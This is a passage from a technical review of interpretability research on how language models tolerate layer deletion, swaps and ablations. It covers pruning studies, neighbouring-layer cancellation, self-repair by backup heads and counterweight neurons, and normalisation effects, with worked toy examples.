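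The damaged models often got stuck in loops. One version of s1.1-7B, with a single layer missing, correctly identified 17 as the prime it needed and then kept repeating the same statement about divisibility. Changing the sampling settings did not fix this, and neither did finetuning on up to 10,000 worked solutions. Finetuning improved the models missing two or three layers, but they still performed worse than the intact model, and the gap widened as the reasoning got longer. Wang and colleagues leave open whether retraining on a much larger scale would work.

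### Losing arithmetic in a single pass

Accumulating errors cannot explain all of the damage, because some of it appears before the model has generated anything. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 200 small arithmetic problems, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only whether it ranked the correct digit first. Deleting single layers near the middle lowered accuracy substantially, even though each answer is one token and needs only one forward pass.

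The same failure also occurs in longer answers. In one word problem, a pruned model correctly worked out that a man had 32 chickens, each laying six eggs a day, but then calculated 32 times 6 as 364 instead of 192.

Shrestha and colleagues next removed a quarter of the layers from several models and tried to restore them. They had each intact model write answers to a large set of instructions and finetuned its pruned version on those answers. The pruned Llama regained about 91% of its original score on multiple-choice tasks, but only 63% on tasks that require generating text. They then made recovery as easy as they could by training all the weights on GSM8K's own training problems.

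| Model | GSM8K before pruning | After pruning | Best score after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | not given in the main text | 11.3% |

The large gains for Qwen and Llama show that the pruned models still had some of what GSM8K requires, or could relearn part of it quickly. The remaining gaps suggest that some of what the deleted layers did is hard to replace.

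A more extreme case is Minitron, a published model made by deleting half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and then training on about 94 billion tokens. The original scores 58% on the one-digit sums, and Shrestha and colleagues report 13% after pruning, barely above the 10% expected from random digits. They found that simple arithmetic did not recover even after the extra training and further finetuning. They consider this only suggestive, because Minitron's makers chose the layers and training data differently and reported better results after later stages of training.

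### Four measures of the same damage

Deleting a layer changes the distribution over next tokens, and each common measure captures a different part of that change. Perplexity depends on the probability of the correct token at every position. Top-token agreement measures only whether the most likely token stays the same. A multiple-choice test compares the probabilities of a few given answers, so if pruning made all of them less likely by the same factor, perplexity on those answers would rise but the score would not change. Long generation depends on thousands of successive token choices, each of which becomes part of the input for the next.

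A hypothetical model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 at every position and the next most likely token 0.2. Damage A changes these probabilities to 0.4 and 0.3 at every position. Damage B lowers the correct token's probability to 0.01 at one position in 1,000 and leaves the rest unchanged. The model always picks the most likely token, and a single changed token makes an answer wrong.

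| Measure | Intact | Damage A | Damage B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.67 | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| Top-token agreement | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Intact answers of 20 tokens | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Intact answers of 8,000 tokens | 100% | 100% | 0.03% |

Damage A raises perplexity much more than damage B, but B ruins long generations while A does them no harm. The example overstates the contrast because real models sometimes correct their mistakes. Wang and colleagues also sampled tokens instead of always choosing the most likely one, which would make damage A cause errors too.

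In real pruning results, the ranking of methods reverses in a similar way. With about 27% of Llama2-7B removed, *ShortGPT* kept 88% of the original multiple-choice average, compared with 73% for LLMPruner, which removes smaller structures within layers. On three tasks with written answers, *ShortGPT* kept 50% and LLMPruner 66%. Both lost almost all of their GSM8K score, and most of the reversal came from StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions. In another test by Men and colleagues, deleting layers from the top down did well on MMLU but gave relatively poor perplexity.

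The pruned Llama2-13B kept 79% of its score on XSum, which asks for short summaries, but only 8% on GSM8K, which requires calculation, so answer length cannot be the only thing that determines how much pruning hurts. A nearly correct token is more likely to spoil a calculation than a summary.

These differences limit what can be concluded from the 72% to 95% reported by Lad and colleagues. At 95%, if disagreements were independent, an intact and an altered model would choose the same 20 tokens in a row only 36% of the time. The range mostly measures how often the deletion changes the top token, not how much ability remains, because many of the differing continuations might be equally good.

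### Redundant for which task?

Shrestha and colleagues deleted single layers and found that which layers a model can spare depends on the task. Removing some early layers from Qwen or some deep ones from Llama made little difference to anything they tested. Other deletions sharply reduced performance in maths or programming but left summaries nearly as good. Without layer 23, Qwen made many more errors in matching parentheses.

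They could also distinguish these losses from general breakdown. Qwen and Llama still wrote fluent text in several of the cases where their maths and code performance dropped most sharply. Mistral without layer 24, by contrast, gave valid answers and then rambled. Judging either case by fluency alone would have been misleading.

A layer's update is redundant here if a particular task can be done without it while the other layers are in place. Removing two layers together may hurt performance even if removing either one alone does not, and Shrestha and colleagues caution against adding up single-layer effects to predict the effect of removing more layers.

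Almost all these experiments record only the output, not how the effect of the missing update changes through later layers. If the top token stays the same after a deletion, the difference may have been small from the start, later layers may have shrunk it, or they may have compensated for it with different updates. The difference may also have reached the last layer at full size but been too small to change the top token.

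## Whether tolerance comes from small updates, damping or repair

Skipping a layer with update f has the same effect as adding −f to the stream just after it. If d is the resulting difference between the two runs after the last layer, the effect on the output is a product of three factors:

change in output = |f| × (|d| / |f|) × (change in output / |d|).

The first factor is the size of the missing update. The second is the gain of the later layers, which is below one if they shrink the difference. The third is how sensitive the readout is to a difference in that direction. The lengths cancel, so the equation holds by definition. The equation is still useful because a small change in output can come from any of the three factors, as these invented deletions show.

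| Explanation | Length of missing update | Gain of later layers | Change in logit gap per unit of difference | Change in logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small update | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Damping | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Insensitive readout | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Only the damped case involves contraction. Self-repair has no separate row because it can look like an insensitive readout. Later components may rotate the difference into directions that hardly affect the output, without changing its length. Some researchers also divide the lengths by the length of the clean state, so their gain includes dilution from any growth in that state.

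### An expanding stack that tolerates deletion

Suppose the state is (100, 1) and each of ten layers makes the second coordinate 10% larger. Any difference in that coordinate also grows by 10% per layer, so the layers don't damp it. But deleting one layer only changes the final second coordinate from 2.59 to 2.36, a difference of 0.24% of the state's length. The output will barely change unless the readout relies heavily on the second coordinate.

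A stack of layers can contract strongly and still give a different output when a layer is deleted. If each of ten layers moves a one-dimensional state halfway to a target, and the target increases by 10 after every layer, then a state that starts at 0 with a first target of 20 gains 10 per layer and ends at 100. Each layer also halves the distance between two runs that start at different values, so the stack contracts strongly. But deleting the last layer leaves the state at 90.

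| | Growing coordinate | Moving target |
|---|---|---|
| A difference of 1 after ten layers | 2.59 | 0.001 |
| Final change after deleting the first layer | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Final change after deleting the last layer | 0.24 | 10 |

The contracting stack tolerates a deletion better than the expanding stack only when the deleted layer is among the first four, because a later deletion leaves too few layers to repair the damage. If contraction explained tolerance in real models, deletions would therefore get steadily more harmful towards the top. Deleting the last layer is often harmful, as expected, but deleting the first is catastrophic, even though the most layers remain to repair the damage.

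### What a swap measures

When layer a comes before layer b, the results of the intact and swapped orders differ, to first order, by

J_b f_a − J_a f_b,

where J_a and J_b are the Jacobians of the two updates. The updates themselves occur in both orders and drop out, which leaves b's response to a's update minus a's response to b's. A swap is harmless if both responses are small or if they happen to be equal, and neither condition implies contraction. If a subtracts 50% of the state and b subtracts 40%, the pair shrinks every difference to 30% of its length in either order. If they add 50% and 40% instead, the pair enlarges every difference to 2.1 times its length, again in either order.

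Swapping two layers can also change the output even when both layers preserve all distances between states, as rotations do. For example, rotating the vector (0, 0, 1) by 90 degrees about the first axis and then by 90 degrees about the second gives (0, −1, 0), while the opposite order gives (1, 0, 0). These two results are 1.41 apart.

Lad and colleagues found that swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them. This comparison measures how little neighbouring layers depend on each other. If layer b hardly responds to layer a's update, f_a, it also passes on the effect of removing f_a almost unchanged. A harmless swap is therefore slight evidence for neutral stability, at least in the direction of f_a.

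### Separating size from gain

In *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) measured the size of missing updates separately from their later growth. They bypassed one layer at a time, excluding the first and last, in six training runs of Pythia-160M and one of OLMo-2 7B. They also injected each layer's missing update at four sizes, from a quarter to nearly all of its length. For each injection, they recorded the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions, which measures how different the two probability distributions are.

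They then tried to predict the logarithm of this divergence on text held out from the fitting. One predictor was the perturbation's size relative to the state. The other, propagation, was this relative size after the final normalisation divided by its value at injection. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each set of predictors explained. Every regression also included the layer's depth.

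| Predictors | Pythia-160M | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the perturbation | 0.514 | 0.394 |
| Propagation through later layers | 0.015 | 0.074 |
| Both | 0.543 | 0.457 |
| Both, with terms for the training checkpoint | 0.623 | 0.456 |

Perturbation size predicts the damage far better than propagation does, which favours small updates over damping as the explanation for harmless deletions. However, the comparison exaggerates size's advantage because the experimenters varied size themselves. For small perturbations, divergence grows roughly with the square of the size, so a fourfold range of sizes produces about a sixteenfold range of divergences. In a further test with perturbations in other directions, adding propagation to a regression that already included size raised R² by 0.10. Propagation is a ratio of relative sizes, so it does not distinguish dilution from damping.

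The size of the missing update and the network's sensitivity to a disturbance of a given size can move in opposite directions during training. Between steps 14,000 and 143,000, the average missing update in Pythia-160M grew from 39% to 59% of the state's length, and the divergence after a deletion rose from 0.072 to 0.122. Over the same period, the response to injections of matched relative size fell slightly, from 0.029 to 0.026. The deletions had become larger, so deletion results alone could wrongly suggest that the rest of the network had become more fragile. In OLMo-2 7B, the updates stayed the same size and deletions became less harmful.

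How Pythia's matched response changed during training also depended on injection size. It rose for the smallest injections and fell for the two largest sizes. Jing and colleagues similarly found that LLaMA-2-7B absorbs larger noise better than smaller noise. Rounding is unlikely to explain the Pythia result, since even the smallest injections were typically around a tenth of the state's length. But the result is a change in the output over training, so it doesn't show that the hidden states converge.

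If later layers specifically compensated for a missing update, they would shrink it more than other perturbations of the same length. Tao and colleagues compared it with random perpendicular directions and with other tokens' missing updates. At the last Pythia checkpoint, the layer's own missing update shrank about 3% more than the random directions but about 3% less than the other tokens' updates. They report no targeted compensation because, before running the test, they had required a difference of roughly 5% against both, along with several other conditions.

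### Late layers that hardly respond to one another

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B and recorded how the updates of later layers changed. If layer l normally writes f_l and writes g_l after the skip, its relative change is

|f_l − g_l| / |f_l|.

The reported effects are the largest values over all tokens of ten school maths problems, so a layer needed only rarely would still show up. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed the updates made by later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed them little, but affected the model's current predictions about as much as skipping an earlier layer did.

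The difference after the last layer is the missing update plus the changes in later updates. If those changes are small, the missing update reaches the readout almost intact. Neutral stability predicts this result, which is hard to explain if late layers correct for whatever is missing.

However, small changes can add up. Suppose the missing update and thirty later updates all have length 10, and each later update changes by 5%, or 0.5. These changes would sum to a length of about 2.7 if their directions were unrelated, but to 15 if they all opposed the difference left by the missing update, which is more than enough to cancel it. Relative change doesn't measure direction, so it can't rule out many weak corrections that add up to a large one.

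Csordás and colleagues also found that, relative to the state, the updates shrink sharply around the middle of the model and grow again only in the last few layers. Small updates therefore account for part of the tolerance. The updates also change direction at about the same depth, from opposing the current state in most first-half layers to reinforcing it in the second half. This reinforcement lengthens the state, so any existing difference becomes smaller relative to it.

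Another version of the experiment skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had little effect, except for a few near the top. This agrees with the finding by Men and colleagues that a model can skip ten layers on its prompt and still solve most of the maths problems it could already solve. But a late skip, like a late injection, leaves few attention blocks to carry the change to later tokens, so the weak effect there is poor evidence of damping.

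They conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the prediction for the current token. Qwen 3 32B was a partial exception. Its early layers seemed to work independently, and later layers drew on their accumulated results.

Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) extended the result to protein models in *From Words to Amino Acids*. They used the same skipping method on 26 models from seven families, which predict the amino acids in a protein much as a language model predicts words. Many of these models let each position attend to the whole sequence. For those models, they hid 15% of the positions, skipped a layer at a random subset of positions, and measured the effect on hidden positions where the layer was not skipped.

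Skipping late layers usually had little effect on other positions, and in several model families the difference between late and earlier layers was greater in larger models. The main exception was ESM3, which also takes the protein's structure as input and whose early layers had the weakest effects. All the models that attend in both directions also had a group of early layers with weak effects, so weak influence on other positions isn't limited to late layers.

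Siji and colleagues measured changes in the output only at positions where they hadn't skipped any layers. Their experiment therefore replicates the weak effect on other tokens, but it doesn't test the finding that late layers matter for the prediction at the position where they are skipped. Only that finding suggests that the missing update survives to the output.

### Layers that cancel their predecessor's update

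*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of cancellation lower in the stack. It compared the updates of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer's update tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, and layers further apart did not generally oppose each other. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was missing early in training and appeared about a fifth of the way through, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

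Researchers rescaled a layer's update before the next layer read it, to test whether the next layer was responding to that update. Doubling the update made the next layer write more strongly against it, and reducing the update had the reverse effect, in a nearly linear relation. When they removed the update completely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the direction of the missing update, especially early in the model.

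This cancellation makes deletion look milder even without any special response to damage. If the next layer normally cancels a fifth of an update, deleting the update also removes that cancellation, so the net loss is only four-fifths of the update.

Patrawala and colleagues also examined the Jacobian J of the next layer's update in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged J with its transpose, which gives a symmetric matrix with perpendicular eigenvectors, and selected the fifty eigenvectors along which the previous update was largest. Where the updates of neighbouring layers opposed each other, the eigenvalues for these directions clustered near −1 and near 0.5. A layer that responds to a perturbation d with −d removes it, and one that responds with 0.5d enlarges it by half. They interpret this as one layer adding several candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones, but they did not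 test this directly.

However, contraction also depends on the length of the layer's response, and averaging J with its transpose discards that length. If a perturbation of length one lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue −0.1 and the response has length 0.5, the perturbation's squared length becomes 1 − 0.2 + 0.25 = 1.05, so it grows. Even an eigenvalue of −1 guarantees complete cancellation only if the response has no component in other directions. So although about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative, we can't infer that the layer contracts 3,000 directions. The lost information matters in Llama 3.1 8B because Fernando and Guitchounts found that its layer updates are far from symmetric at every depth.

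The scaling experiment shows that some layers counteract certain changes to their input while reinforcing others. The counteraction occurs mostly before the last third of the model.

### Self-repair after an ablation

Researchers first noticed self-repair when they compared two measures of a component's importance. The direct effect is what the component's output contributes to a token's logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers remove (ablate) that output and let later components respond. If the logit falls by less than the direct effect, later components have compensated. For example, if an attention head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3.

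McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied whole attention layers in Google DeepMind's 32-layer Chinchilla 7B model. For 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a person played, they replaced a layer's output with its output on a different prompt. In their examples, one later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, while late MLP blocks, which had been lowering the answer's logit, lowered it less. Other attention layers hardly changed.

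At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from the MLP blocks. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, so exposure to missing parts during training cannot explain the result.

A backup component and an MLP block that stops suppressing can produce the same measurement. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron always subtracts 70% of whatever the head writes. The head's net contribution is 0.3, so removing it lowers the logit by 0.3. Now suppose the neuron does nothing in normal operation and adds 0.7 only when the head is removed. The logit then falls from 1 to 0.7, which is also a drop of 0.3. Since the head's direct effect is 1 in both cases, both count as 0.7 of self-repair, although the neuron is a backup only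 in the second.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. Many late heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. They traced part of the self-repair to small groups of neurons that had been suppressing the head's contribution. These groups also varied between tokens. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair.

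*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tests whether such components switch on after damage or respond in proportion all along. The researchers asked four chat models whether short statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually reduced the signal from these neurons to zero and then reversed it, and measured the contribution of 81 later neurons and other directions.

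For 68 of the 81 candidate components, the contribution varied linearly with signal strength, with a reliable slope. Sixteen moved with the signal and 52 against it. A line fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the opposing components are counterweights that push against the signal in every normal run, and that ablation merely releases them. However, the linear relationship held only between the normal signal and its full reversal. They also chose the 81 candidates for their links to words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical.

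### How much of the repair is normalisation?

Some repair needs no later attention or MLP block at all. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream, and the final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which raises the remaining logits. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, Rushing and Nanda show that the logit changes by

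(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

If a logit is 15, a head contributed 0.5 to it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the formula gives a change of 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in the divisor appears to repair more than half of the loss.

Renormalisation has a much smaller effect on the prediction. Suppose the next most likely token has a logit of 12, to which the head contributed nothing, and the gap between the two tokens was 3. The gap would fall to 2.5 without renormalisation and to 2.55 with it. Renormalisation therefore restores 0.29 of the 0.5 lost from the correct token's logit, but only 0.05 of the 0.5 lost from the gap, which determines the odds between the two tokens.

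Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers and models, normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. They capped each token's share between 0% and 100% before averaging, and they treat the result as a rough indication. They also describe it as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, setting the output to zero shortened the stream on every token they examined, while substituting output from other text shortened it on 91% of tokens. Deleting a layer sets its entire output to zero, so renormalisation may contribute more to deletion results than to those of the usual ablation studies.

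Later work attributes less to normalisation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) repeated ablations while holding the normalisation divisors at their clean values. Attention heads already known to act as backups kept about 80% of their increased contribution and became easier to distinguish from other heads. Ahmad and colleagues attribute no more than 4.5% of the responses they checked to renormalisation. They measured the gap between the logits of true and false answers, whereas Rushing and Nanda measured a single logit, so the example above may explain part of the disagreement.

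### Restoring an answer without restoring the state

Suppose the first coordinate of a three-dimensional state determines the correct token's logit. Removing a head changes the state by (−5, −8, 0), a difference of length 9.4. A backup head responds by adding (4, 0, 8), which makes the difference (−1, −8, 8), with length 11.4. The backup has restored 80% of the lost logit but moved the state further from the clean state. A layer that halved every difference would leave (−2.5, −4, 0), which is closer to the clean state but restores only half of the lost logit.

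A layer that contracts all nearby states shrinks a difference whatever caused it, whereas a backup head responds to the absence of one particular signal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets at a similar depth whose removal did about as much damage as removing the heads with known backups. Removing the 16 closest matches did not trigger the same backups, so the backups were not responding to the size of the disturbance.

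Rushing and Nanda suggest how repair might work without any mechanism for detecting damage. An early component writes a signal that a task needs doing, and the first head able to do the task does it and clears the signal. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head does the task. This account predicts that a head will write less when an experimenter adds the head's own output to its input. Some heads do write less, but others write more. A random perturbation would not usually resemble an unfinished task, so this kind of repair gives little reason to expect a model to correct random noise.

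Counterweights are closer to contraction because they oppose a signal in proportion to its strength, and so remove a fixed share of any excess. But Ahmad and colleagues measured the counterweights' effect on the verdict, which doesn't show whether the signal itself shrinks. A counterweight could leave the signal in the residual stream and cancel its influence on the verdict by writing in a different direction.

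The strong repair in Chinchilla and the absence of targeted compensation in Pythia may be compatible because the studies measured different quantities. McGrath and colleagues followed the logit of one token, while Tao and colleagues followed the relative size of the whole difference between the ablated and original activations. A few components can restore most of a logit without noticeably shrinking a difference spread over hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The studies also used different models, texts and ablations, so only measuring both quantities after the same ablation would show whether the results agree.
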